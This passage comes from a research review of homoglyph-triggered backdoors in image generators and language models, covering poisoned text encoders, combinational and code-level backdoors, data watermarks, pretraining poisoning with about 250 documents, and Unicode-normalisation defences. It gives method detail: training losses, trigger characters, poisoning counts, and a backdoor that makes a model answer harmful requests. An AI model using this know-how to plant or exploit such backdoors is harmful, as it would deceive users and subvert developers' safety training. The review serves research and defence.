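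To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they generated pairs of images from prompts such as "A small town", with and without a foreign letter as an extra word. Both images in a pair started from the same noise. A separate CLIP model scored how well each image matched a prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". The relative bias is the average proportion by which the letter raised that score:

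$$\text{relative bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S(\tilde{x}_i, z_i) - S(x_i, z_i)}{S(x_i, z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the prompt that names the culture, $x_i$ the image made without the letter, $\tilde{x}_i$ the image made with it, and $S$ the score. If the letter raises a score from 0.20 to 0.25, that pair contributes 25 per cent. The Greek letter mainly changed buildings, while the Korean one strongly affected people. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker but noticeable effect.

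Struppek and colleagues traced the cause to the CLIP text encoder, which gives letters of the same script similar embeddings. When they added the difference between the embeddings of a Korean and a Latin letter to the embedding of an English prompt, the pictures looked Korean, although the prompt's text had not changed. CLIP's associations between scripts and cultures were statistically significant for all five groups of characters they tested. A multilingual version, trained on about a hundred languages, had no significant associations. The ordinary encoder's training data probably contained Greek letters mainly in captions of Greek scenes.

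The encoder therefore already represents the look-alike differently from the ordinary letter and passes the difference on to the diffusion model, even in a word as unimportant as "of". An attacker's training only has to give that difference a new meaning. Experimenters also can't treat a strange picture as proof of a backdoor. With an untampered encoder, a Greek letter in the prompt may produce a picture of a Greek temple, but a Cyrillic letter would not be expected to produce one particular singer.

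### How the backdoor gets into the encoder

*Rickrolling the Artist*, from the same research group, is named after an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In its opening example, a user asks Stable Diffusion for a boat on a lake, but the model draws Rick Astley because one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic.

The attacker downloads a clean encoder, alters it and publishes the result, perhaps under a web address that resembles the original's. He needs English captions, but no images, no access to CLIP's training data and no knowledge of the victim's diffusion model. He might get the trigger into other people's prompts by offering a tool that he says improves them.

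The method uses two copies of the clean encoder. One copy, the teacher, never changes. Training alters only the other copy, the student, which becomes the backdoored encoder. Each training step combines two losses:

1. The utility loss compares how the two copies encode the same ordinary prompt. Reducing it keeps the student's behaviour close to the original's.
2. The backdoor loss compares the student's embedding of a prompt that contains the trigger with the teacher's embedding of the attacker's target prompt. Reducing it teaches the student to treat the first prompt as if it were the second.

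With $E$ for the teacher and $\tilde{E}$ for the student, the total is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} d\big(E(w), \tilde{E}(w)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\big(E(y_t), \tilde{E}(v \oplus \tau)\big)$$

$X'$ and $X$ are batches of captions, $\tau$ is the trigger and $y_t$ is the target prompt. The distance $d$ shrinks as the directions of two embeddings get closer. The weight $\beta$, normally 0.1, sets how much the backdoor counts relative to ordinary behaviour.

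The unmodified encoder is a good teacher because it already produces the correct embeddings for both losses. It can encode ordinary prompts, and it can also encode the target prompt, "A photo of Rick Astley dancing", which the attacker only has to type. The student learns to imitate embeddings that the diffusion model can already use, so the diffusion model needs no retraining.

The target can replace the whole prompt or change one aspect of it. Suppose the original prompt is "A dog on a sofa, photo" and the trigger is a Cyrillic о:

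| Attack | Prompt for the student | Prompt for the teacher | Intended picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompt | Every o is Cyrillic | "A photo of Rick Astley dancing" | Rick Astley, with no dog |
| Target attribute | Only one o is Cyrillic, here the first in "photo" | "A dog on a sofa, black and white photo" | The same scene in black and white |

In the attribute attack, the attribute replaces the word that contains the trigger. An attacker who wants to keep the original scene therefore adds an extra word and puts the trigger in it.

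The same training can also make an encoder ignore look-alikes. Struppek and colleagues trained the student to encode a prompt containing a look-alike, such as a non-Latin o, the same way the teacher encoded the ordinary version. After 500 training steps, this "homoglyph unlearning" had removed nearly all the cultural bias caused by five chosen characters.

### What the altered encoders did

*Rickrolling the Artist* tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and changed only its text encoder. Adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single V100, a data-centre graphics card.

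They used a clean CLIP model to score how well the pictures from triggered prompts matched the target prompt. They did not report an attack success rate, since a picture can match a description to varying degrees. To test ordinary behaviour, they used the encoder to classify photographs from ImageNet-V2, a standard collection. CLIP does this by comparing a photograph's embedding with the embedding of each category name and choosing the closest.

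| Encoder | Match between picture and target prompt | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, given the target prompt itself | 30.31 | 69.82% |
| Trained with the utility loss only | 15.69 | 69.11% |
| Trained with both losses | 30.79 | 69.24% |
| Trained with the backdoor loss only | 29.06 | 2.21% |

With both losses, one look-alike letter worked about as well as asking for the target openly. The difference between 30.31 and 30.79 means little, because the first figure covers 35 target prompts and the second only five. The model in the second row is the kind of control missing from Li and colleagues' experiment with abusive comments. It received the same extra training without the backdoor, and its pictures did not match the target, so the foreign letter alone cannot explain the result. Its accuracy also fell slightly, which suggests that the extra training, not the backdoor, caused the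 small drop in the third row.

Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes of o worked as well as the Cyrillic one. The researchers also put up to 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger character and target. With whole-prompt targets, adding more backdoors made the embeddings match their targets less closely and slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy, but the triggers still produced the intended pictures. Attribute backdoors hardly interfered with one another. An encoder with 32 backdoors also worked without modification in an image search system, where the query "A boat on a lake, oil painting" returned different pictures depending on which character replaced an o.

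The paper reports two kinds of failure. A whole-prompt backdoor sometimes leaves traces of the original description, particularly when the trigger is in an added keyword. The attacker may have to change more than one letter to remove these traces. An attribute backdoor sometimes fails to change subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) later repeated the attribute attack with black-and-white photography as the target and found a side effect that these measurements had missed. Their trigger was apparently an accented o, which a reader could see, but the backdoor affected images from prompts without it. The backdoored model produced a colour picture for the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat".

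Chen and Zhu compared 120 prompts that asked, in various wordings, for black-and-white pictures with 120 that used neutral words such as "photo". On average, the backdoor shifted the first group's embeddings 9.4 times as far as the second's. Some pictures in the first group matched their prompts about a third less well than before, while those in the second were almost unaffected. General tests of clean performance hide such failures because they average over thousands of prompts, few of which ask for the attacker's chosen style.

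When the target was a dog instead of a style, however, Chen and Zhu found no significant overall loss in related prompts. The fourth premise's claim that the model otherwise behaves normally therefore holds better for some targets than for others.

### Why this differs from poisoning the data

The attacker in *Rickrolling the Artist* controls the training, the data and the loss. In the standard experiment, the student trained on 3,200 triggered prompts and 12,800 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 20 per cent. Li and colleagues needed a rate of 0.3 per cent for their comment filter. The Rickrolling experiment therefore cannot show whether a few altered captions on the web would have the same effect.

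An attacker who relied on scraped data would have no teacher model to provide the target embedding. The attacker would have to publish pictures of Rick Astley with captions about boats and lakes, each containing the Cyrillic letter, and hope that the encoder learned to connect the letter with Astley among hundreds of millions of other pairs. The mismatch between pictures and captions might also expose the attack. *Rickrolling the Artist* mentions an earlier attack in which Carlini and Terzis poisoned CLIP's training data, but they put their trigger in the images. Testing that attack required training CLIP from scratch, which takes hundreds of GPU hours per model.

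CLIP learned its cultural biases without an attacker, which is indirect evidence that captions can teach an encoder to connect a letter with a kind of picture. But genuine Greek captions contain whole Greek words and accompany suitable pictures, while a hidden trigger would be one letter in an English caption with the wrong picture. Captions containing the trigger would probably also be much rarer.

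Poisoned data can also give image generators backdoors whose triggers are not look-alike characters. Chen and Zhu reproduced one such attack, Nightshade, with 100 mislabelled pet photographs and the word "dog" as the trigger. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a clean-label attack, in which every altered picture still fits its caption. Its text trigger combines synonyms and sentence structure.

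### Splitting the backdoor between two components

People who build their own image generators often combine an encoder from one source with a diffusion model from another. *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) presents CBACT2I, a backdoor designed for this situation that works only if the victim combines an altered version of each. Its two triggers are the Cyrillic а (U+0430), which is a true look-alike, and the ordinary word "McDonald".

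When the altered encoder receives the trigger, it replaces the first vector of the embedding with a marker, a vector whose numbers are all 2. The altered diffusion model has learned to produce the attacker's picture when this marker is present. The attack needs both altered parts, because a clean encoder never produces the marker and a clean diffusion model hasn't learned to respond to it.

The attacker can therefore force the system to reproduce one specific image. A backdoor in the encoder alone can only substitute another description, which the diffusion model may draw in many ways. With the Cyrillic trigger, the output had a structural similarity of 0.94 to the chosen image, where 1 means identical. When Jiang and colleagues combined the altered diffusion model with a clean encoder, the similarity was only 0.11. For the altered encoder with a clean diffusion model, they show example pictures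 but don't measure how often the attack succeeded.

The Cyrillic letter also served as a trigger for making pictures look like Van Gogh's paintings. A classifier recognised the style in 94.24 per cent of them, compared with 93.85 per cent for the word trigger. The look-alike therefore worked about as well as the word, and its advantage was that it was harder to notice. The experiments with other encoders and diffusion models used only a word trigger, so they do not show that the Cyrillic letter would work equally well with them.

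A user who tests either altered component with otherwise clean components may see nothing wrong, even if the test includes the trigger. But the attacker has to persuade the same victim to choose both altered components, which greatly reduces the number of people he can reach.

### Newer models with several encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, two from the CLIP family and a much larger one called T5-XXL. If an attacker alters only one, the other two still encode the user's real prompt. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested which encoders an attacker has to change. They trained each encoder separately with the Rickrolling method. The trigger was a true look-alike, a Cyrillic о in place of a Latin o.

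They also tried a cheaper kind of training, which leaves an encoder's original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Instead of 5.6 billion parameters in the three encoders, the attacker then trains between 6.3 and 11.4 million:

| What the attacker changes | Encoders he has to alter | ASR with the cheaper training |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | All three | 99% |
| One object, such as a dog | The larger CLIP encoder | 99% |
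| The style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% |
| An action, such as pointing | Both CLIP encoders | 77% |

For whole-prompt attacks, altering only the two CLIP encoders gave an ASR of 70 per cent. Replacing an action was difficult even with all three encoders altered, probably because the diffusion model also influences how figures interact. The clean model had an ASR of zero for every target. Chen and colleagues used automatic judges to decide whether each picture showed the target, and used only 50 captions for the whole-prompt and style tests, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

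*Rickrolling the Artist* left open whether the attack works on other encoders and image generators, and these results partly answer that question. Additional encoders make some attacks more laborious, but changing one object still requires altering only one encoder, and few of its parameters need training.

### A trigger written into the model's code

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, dispense with training the backdoor altogether. Their attacker adds a few instructions to the program code that comes with a model. For image generators including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1, the trigger is a Cyrillic о, again a true look-alike. The code checks the tokens for the trigger and changes the model's internal representation if it is present:

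$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) + s\,T(x)$$

$\phi(x)$ is the representation at one layer of the model. $T(x)$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The vector $s$ pushes the representation towards the attacker's aim. The attacker finds $s$ by running two small sets of prompts through the model, one with the concept he wants to add and one without it. He subtracts the second set's average representation from the first's and multiplies the result by a strength he chooses.

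Without the trigger, the added term is exactly zero, so the backdoor cannot damage clean prompts in the way that Chen and Zhu observed after training. The attack also doesn't need the first half of the fourth premise, that the model learns the trigger from few examples, because the model has nothing to learn. But the trigger check is in the code, where a careful reader could find it. Briglia and colleagues propose examining this code as well as the model's learned parameters.

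### Triggers that readers could see

Some papers call a trigger invisible or a homoglyph even though it looks visibly different from the ordinary letter. *Rickrolling the Artist* lists 17 possible replacements for a Latin o. Seven come from other scripts, including Cyrillic, Greek and Armenian, and the other ten are Latin o's with marks such as a tilde or a circumflex. An attacker who wants many well-hidden triggers therefore soon runs out of good look-alikes for one letter and has to use several letters.

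Researchers who reproduced the attack to test detection methods used a similar mixture. *BlackMirror* (2026) calls the ô in "phôto" visually indiscernible, although the accent is visible at normal size. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists six triggers. The Armenian օ (U+0585) closely resembles o, but õ and á have visible accents. Another trigger is printed as an o but has the code point of the Cyrillic capital psi, Ѱ (U+0470), so either the letter or the number is probably a misprint.

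Visible accents hardly weaken the evidence that an encoder can learn such triggers, because the substitution changes the tokens it receives whether or not a person can see the difference. They do weaken the first premise, that a person checking the text does not notice the substitution. A user who copies a prompt might wonder about the accent in "phôto" and correct it, but would see no sign of a Cyrillic о.

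Other attacks use no unusual characters. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) trains the text encoder to respond to a particular sentence structure, so a program that searches prompts for foreign letters would not find the trigger.

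## How little data a model needs, and what can set the trigger off by accident

Li and colleagues' question-answering model learned its trigger from 27 altered questions during fine-tuning. An attacker who plants altered text on websites mainly reaches an earlier stage, pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token in billions of words of general text, much of it from the web. A few hundred altered documents might have no effect at that stage.

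Wei and colleagues put look-alike letters into pretraining text without tying them to a hidden behaviour. A later, much larger experiment did plant a hidden behaviour through pretraining text, but with a different kind of trigger.

### Marking documents with look-alike letters

Wei and colleagues wanted to help authors prove that a company had trained a model on their work. A model seldom reproduces a document word for word if the document appeared only a few times in its training data, so its output is usually not enough to prove this. The researchers suggest adding a secret mark, which they call a data watermark, to all of an author's documents before publication. The author can later test whether a model has learned the mark.

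One kind of mark uses look-alike letters. The researchers compiled 28 substitutions for uppercase and lowercase Latin letters, accepting a look-alike only if it looked identical in both Arial and Consolas, two default fonts of a popular browser. Their list, which includes the Cyrillic а and е and the Greek ο, is much stricter than the Unicode list that Li and colleagues used. The marked text therefore satisfies the first premise, that a reader does not notice the substitution, at least in those two fonts.

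Chance decides which letters the author replaces, in one of two ways:

- In the global version, the author in effect tosses a coin for each of the 28 letters. If the coin for "a" lands heads, every "a" in every document becomes Cyrillic. This allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, different marks.
- In the word-level version, the author tosses separate coins for each different word. "Have" may become "hаve" throughout the collection while "dream" stays as it is. An average word has 2.5 replaceable letters, and a collection of 256 documents contained roughly 118,000 different words, so one mark takes about 295,000 coin tosses.

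### Testing whether a model knows the mark

A model that never trained on the author's documents has no reason to find the real mark more familiar than any other mark that the coins could have produced. The test relies on this:

1. The author computes the model's loss on the marked documents. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts each next token. Wei and colleagues average it over the last 512 tokens.
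2. The author makes many other versions of the same documents, each with new coin tosses, and computes the loss on each version.
3. The author counts how many of these versions have a lower loss than the real one. Their share is the p-value. If it is very small, an innocent model would hardly ever produce such a result, and the author can conclude that the model trained on the marked documents.

When the real mark beats every alternative, the p-value no longer shows by how much. The researchers therefore also report a Z-score:

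$$Z = \frac{L_{\text{real}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$L_{\text{real}}$ is the loss on the real mark, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the alternatives. If the alternatives have a mean loss of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the real mark has a loss of 3.80, the Z-score is −4. A score of −2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, and Wei and colleagues consider −4 strong enough for most purposes.

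The alternative marks serve the same purpose as a clean model in a backdoor experiment. GPT-2's tokenizer breaks "hаve" into rare pieces, which raises the loss, but it does the same to the altered words in every alternative. A lower loss on the real mark therefore reflects what the model learned from the documents.

### What the models remembered

Most of the experiments used models with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each model trained for one pass over 100 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. With 256 marked documents, the word-level mark was nearly as strong as 20 random characters added to the end of each document. The global mark was weaker because it involves fewer random choices.

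Wei and colleagues also built random strings from tokens of different frequencies, and the models memorized the strings of rarer tokens better. The researchers suspect that rare tokens cause larger adjustments during training. A Cyrillic letter in an English word also produces rare tokens, so the result suggests that a look-alike is fairly easy to learn, but the test didn't include any.

When several authors each marked 256 documents using their own coin tosses, their look-alike marks weakened one another, while random strings were hardly affected. The word "have", for example, has only two replaceable letters and so only four possible spellings. Once a few authors have marked their work, the model has been trained on most of these spellings, so the alternatives in the test are almost as familiar to it as the real mark.

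The researchers then kept the number of marked documents at 256 and enlarged the model and the training data. More data weakened the mark in the 70-million-parameter model, but the mark stayed strong in a model with 410 million parameters. When model and data both grew, by up to about six times, the marks remained strong. Look-alike marks followed the same pattern as random strings but were generally weaker.

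Earlier research on memorisation helps explain this. A model's loss on a string falls when the string appears in a training batch, then slowly rises while the string is absent. More clean text means longer gaps between appearances, and larger models seem to retain more during them.

Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They used hashes, which are random-looking strings generated by computers, that happened to occur repeatedly in its training data. BLOOM reliably recognised those that occurred at least 90 times, and some long ones that occurred only 12 times. Look-alike marks might need more repetitions, since they were weaker than random strings in the smaller models.

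### When every document carries the mark

In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA language model on book passages carrying the look-alike mark, then tested whether its predictions revealed which passages it had trained on. The look-alike mark did slightly better than their own method, which replaces words with rarer synonyms and achieved an AUC of 95.9 per cent.

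But fine-tuning on the look-alikes made the model much worse at predicting other passages. German and colleagues measured this with perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model predicts a text as well as if it chose each token at random from 50 equally likely ones. They divided the original model's perplexity by the fine-tuned model's, so 100 per cent would mean no change. The result was 94 per cent after fine-tuning on unmarked passages and 0.0005 per cent after fine-tuning on passages with look-alikes.

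The second figure implies that perplexity rose 200,000-fold. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of 32,000. A model can do worse than that only if it is confident and wrong, for example because it has learned to predict a foreign letter in nearly every word. The measurement could also be faulty.

A look-alike backdoor would not necessarily ruin a model, because most training examples in a backdoor attack are in ordinary letters and keep teaching the model to handle them normally. When German and colleagues put their synonym mark in only 5 per cent of the passages, the ratio was 91 per cent, compared with about 79 per cent when every passage carried it. But the look-alike result shows that the second half of the fourth premise, that the model otherwise behaves normally, depends on the attacker leaving enough text unaltered.

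### Remembering a pattern and acting on it

Suppose an author's marked documents often contain "I hаve a dog", followed by an ordinary sentence about the dog. A model trained on them assigns a higher probability to the spelling "hаve". It also learns to continue with ordinary text after that spelling, whereas a backdoor only works if the model learns to produce something unusual there.

In symbols, the loss test depends largely on the first of these probabilities, and a backdoor depends on the second:

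$$P(\tau \mid \text{the text before it}) \qquad\qquad P(y_t \mid x \oplus \tau)$$

The probability that the model gives to the look-alike spelling $\tau$ is separate from the probability that it gives to the attacker's output $y_t$ once that spelling is in its input. Either can be high while the other is low. For instance, a backdoored classifier never has to predict the trigger.

The two measurements also differ in sensitivity. A hypothesis test can detect a small difference in loss by averaging over hundreds of tokens, but an attack success rate (ASR) of 90 per cent requires a large change in behaviour. Wei and colleagues' findings therefore support only part of the fourth premise. Their models learned from look-alike letters instead of discarding them as noise, and a few hundred documents were enough to make one pattern of substitutions more familiar than another. The findings don't show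 whether so few documents can also connect a pattern to an output.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment to date on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained 72 models from scratch. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the attacker wanted the models to produce gibberish after it.

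Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training data. They gave larger models more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter, as developers would when trying to use their computing power well. For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the poisoning rate therefore fell as the models grew:

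| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, even though these made up a smaller share of the larger models' training data. The poisoning rate therefore did not determine success. With 250 documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was already enough to make text noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 documents.

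Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, which is far less realistic than planting 250.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, to make the same switch. It reached an ASR above 80 per cent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

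Souly and colleagues estimate from their fine-tuning experiments that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given attack success rate grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises log log *n* from 1.93 to 2.44 (using natural logarithms), so a dataset a hundred times larger would need only about a quarter more poisoned examples. They warn that other formulas could fit their data too.

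Model size may explain the apparent conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that extra clean data weakened a mark in their smallest model. That model was far smaller than any of Souly and colleagues' models, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models retained the mark. The tasks also differ, and recognising one long pattern among many similar ones may take more memory than learning that gibberish follows a certain word.

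### How long such a backdoor lasts

In its summary of the research, Anthropic stresses that these were simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour. More complicated behaviour might need more examples. After pretraining, developers also train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this may remove the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues simulated this further training for the German-switching backdoor by training the models on German questions with English answers. With at least 100 such examples, the attack success rate of the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30 per cent, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. However, these examples directly countered the hidden behaviour, and real developers would not know which behaviour to counter. Continued training on ordinary text removed Pythia's backdoor only slowly.

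An attacker can avoid some of this by poisoning the later training instead. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, to answer harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Putting many poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning worked well, and spreading poisoned examples evenly through it worked best. But when all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the ASR close to zero.

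Clean performance is harder to judge here. After fine-tuning with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the Llama model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95 to 75 per cent. A model fine-tuned without the poison scored only 50 per cent, so the fall seems to come from the fine-tuning data rather than the backdoor. The fall was partly due to format, because the fine-tuned models often explained an answer instead of giving its letter. Pythia's scores on standard tests hardly changed when the researchers poisoned its pretraining.

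### Whether a look-alike would need as few examples

None of the triggers in these experiments was a look-alike. A reader would immediately notice the word SUDO in angle brackets or three invented Latin names. Wei and colleagues used convincing look-alikes but attached no behaviour to them, so none of these experiments measures how many documents it would take to make a hidden Cyrillic letter work as a trigger.

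We might expect a similar number, since a language model receives both kinds of trigger as tokens. Rare tokens were also easier to remember in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to respond to look-alikes from tens of examples, in the same range as for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

But a single letter is a weaker signal than a separate word. If a model was trained on a lot of Russian, the token for Cyrillic а appeared millions of times in its training data, nearly always followed by normal text. The model would have to learn that the letter means something different between Latin letters. The trigger's position may matter too. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining data, the gibberish started immediately after the trigger, whereas a look-alike in the first word of a question may be hundreds of tokens away from the answer.

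An experimenter could settle this fairly easily by repeating the fine-tuning experiments with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin-sounding words. A control group of models fine-tuned on the same altered text, but with normal answers, would show how much of the effect came from the letter alone.

### What the model takes the trigger to be

The fifth premise is that the trigger does not occur by accident. Whether this holds depends on what the model learned, which may differ from what the attacker intended. Fendley and colleagues distinguish "concrete" triggers, which are fixed changes to the text such as inserting a certain string, from "meta-triggers", which can be any text that meets a condition. Replacing one letter with a look-alike is a concrete trigger, but a model may learn a broader condition from it.

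Suppose all the attacker's examples contain a Cyrillic а inside an English word, as in "hаve". The model could learn at least three rules from these examples, which are to react to this one code point, to any word that mixes scripts, or to any rare token. The table applies these rules to three innocent sentences. Its entries follow from the rules' definitions and from how tokenizers work, not from an experiment.

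| Innocent text | Rule: Cyrillic а | Rule: any mixed-script word | Rule: any rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My aunt makes окрошка every summer." | Perhaps | No | Depends on the model |
| "The wave's speed is λf." | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| "Photo by 𝓵𝓾𝓷𝓪" | No | No | Yes |

The Russian word окрошка, a cold soup, ends in a Cyrillic а, so a program that searched for that code point would find it. But a language model receives tokens, and its tokenizer may merge the а with the letters before it. The model would then not receive the token it learned from "hаve", so a rule based on one letter covers fewer words in practice than it seems to. Окрошка also doesn't mix scripts as "hаve" does. Its tokens are rare for a model trained mostly on English but common for one trained on a lot of Russian.

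Physicists write wavelength times frequency as λf, which mixes Greek and Latin letters in one word, as do Δt and πr. A backdoor triggered by mixed-script words would react to many physics and mathematics texts, even though none of them contains a look-alike letter. Greek letters are common in scientific writing, so their tokens are unlikely to count as rare.

The username is written in mathematical letters, so it passes a check for mixed scripts. But its tokens are rare, and Altıntaş and colleagues found that many models handle such letters badly. Li and colleagues' BERT models could easily have learned this broadest rule, because their trigger often reached them as just [UNK].

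The model can learn which of the three rules is right only from clean examples, because the attacker's examples fit all three equally well. If the clean data contains a username in decorative letters with a normal output, the rule about rare tokens makes a wrong prediction there, and training pushes the model away from it. General pretraining text contains many Russian words, formulas and decorative letters, while a small fine-tuning set of English film reviews may contain none. If the attacker always uses the same letter, a backdoor from pretraining is therefore likely to have a more precise trigger than one from narrow fine-tuning.

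Souly and colleagues came close to measuring this precision. They tested their models with triggers that looked similar to the real one but differed from it, and called the share of normal responses near-trigger accuracy. For one Llama model, the results were:

| Input | How the model responded |
|---|---|
| Harmful request with the real trigger | Complied with 96% |
| Harmful request with a similar trigger | Behaved normally in 93% of cases |
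| Harmful request with no trigger | Refused all |

So a false trigger set off the backdoor about 7 per cent of the time. In one Pythia experiment, near-trigger accuracy fell during poisoning but returned to almost 100 per cent as the model kept training on clean text, while the backdoor faded slowly. This fits the idea that clean text makes a trigger more precise. It also suggests that attackers benefit when a model sees the poisoned data well before pretraining ends.

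### How often look-alikes occur in ordinary text

A broad rule does little harm to the attacker if few texts satisfy it. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, counted unusual characters in every Instagram post by 13 fashion brands in 2022. Of 199,666 words and other units such as emojis, 899 (about one in 222) contained what he counts as homoglyphs.

Forever 21 alone accounted for 765 of the 899, a rate of one in every 34 units of its text. The rate across the other twelve brands was about one in 1,300, and DKNY had none. The use of decorative letters evidently depends on house style, so an average across many writers is a poor guide to any particular one. A backdoor that reacted to all rare tokens might never go off by accident for one customer but do so constantly for another.

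Di Cristofaro counts characters that Unicode treats as variants of others, such as decorative letters and joined letters like ﬁ, as well as accented letters stored in two pieces. The brand name Chloé, for example, appeared 256 times with é as a single character and 11 times with e followed by a separate accent. The two forms look the same on screen but have different code points, and presumably nobody intended the difference. Software can therefore produce the kind of invisible variation an attacker might use as a trigger.

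He left out confusables such as Cyrillic а because their resemblance depends on the font. But his list of the non-Latin scripts found in the posts contains only Chinese characters, two Japanese scripts and Braille, which implies that none of the 6,163 posts contained a Cyrillic or Greek letter.

Such letters could still be common enough to matter to a large service. If one post in about 2,050 contained one, a sample of this size would have a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. At that rate, nearly 490 of every million similar posts would contain one. The rate on the web as a whole is probably higher, because English posts from fashion brands are especially unlikely to contain Russian or formulas.

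Some people also use look-alikes on purpose without knowing of any backdoor. Di Cristofaro cites research on tweets that use homoglyphs to mask hate speech, which can disrupt detection tools. If Wei and colleagues' watermark became popular, authors would add many more mixed-script words to the web. Those words could set off an existing backdoor, but new models trained on them would also learn that ordinary sentences follow such words.

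Accidental activation exposes a backdoor only if somebody notices and investigates the result. A user who asked about wavelengths and got a page of gibberish would probably complain. Someone who disguised an insult with Cyrillic letters and got it past a backdoored comment filter would have no reason to complain, and the filter's owner would probably assume that the filter had just failed to recognize the disguised words.

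## Defences: normalising text, checking scripts and testing models

The argument's second premise is that the substituted character reaches the tokenizer unchanged. Many programs already rewrite text before a model receives it, usually for reasons unrelated to security. Only some kinds of rewriting remove a look-alike trigger.

### Unicode's four normalisation forms

Unicode often has more than one way to encode the same character. For example, é can be one code point, or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation rewrites text so that these variants become identical, which lets a program match them by comparing code points.

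The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* defines four ways to normalise text. NFD and NFC treat two encodings as the same only if they should always look and behave alike, as the two versions of é do. NFKD and NFKC also merge characters that share a meaning but differ in style, such as n and the mathematical letter 𝔫. The forms ending in D leave accents separate from their letters, while those ending in C recombine them.

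| Original | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é, one code point | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| ﬁ, one joined character | ﬁ | ﬁ | f + i | f + i |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 | 25 |
| 𝔫, mathematical Fraktur | 𝔫 | 𝔫 | n | n |
| Greek question mark, U+037E | Semicolon | Semicolon | Semicolon | Semicolon |
| а, Cyrillic | а | а | а | а |

The last row matters most here because none of the four normalisation forms changes Cyrillic а. Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin a it resembles, whereas it treats 𝔫 as a Latin n in a special style.

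NFKC would have stopped the translation trigger that Li and colleagues give as their example, because it turns 𝑼𝔫𝚏ortunately back into "Unfortunately". It would not have stopped the Cyrillic о that made Stable Diffusion draw Rick Astley. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, so it would stop the first kind of trigger but not the second.

Li and colleagues' experiments drew on the whole list of confusable characters, so NFKC would have removed only some of their triggers. If NFKC converted four out of five look-alikes of each letter, a trigger containing three look-alikes picked at random would have a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of keeping at least one. One can be enough, because BERT replaces a whole word with [UNK] if it contains a single letter that BERT cannot represent.

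Di Cristofaro measured how much NFKC merges by applying it to 8,160 different characters, all either Latin letters or signs that belong to no particular script. This left 5,850 different characters. But only 86 of the 711 characters in Unicode's extended Latin blocks changed, so most accented and unusual Latin letters stay as they are. These include the ô in "phôto", which some researchers have used as a trigger for image generators.

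He also found that software may apply NFKC incompletely. SketchEngine, a program for analysing large collections of text, normalised most characters but missed a few special forms of c and q. Di Cristofaro thinks the omission was deliberate, but outdated character data could also explain it, since the program recognised none of the emoji introduced in Unicode versions 14 and 15. A defender who relies on a library's normalisation should therefore test it on the characters that matter.

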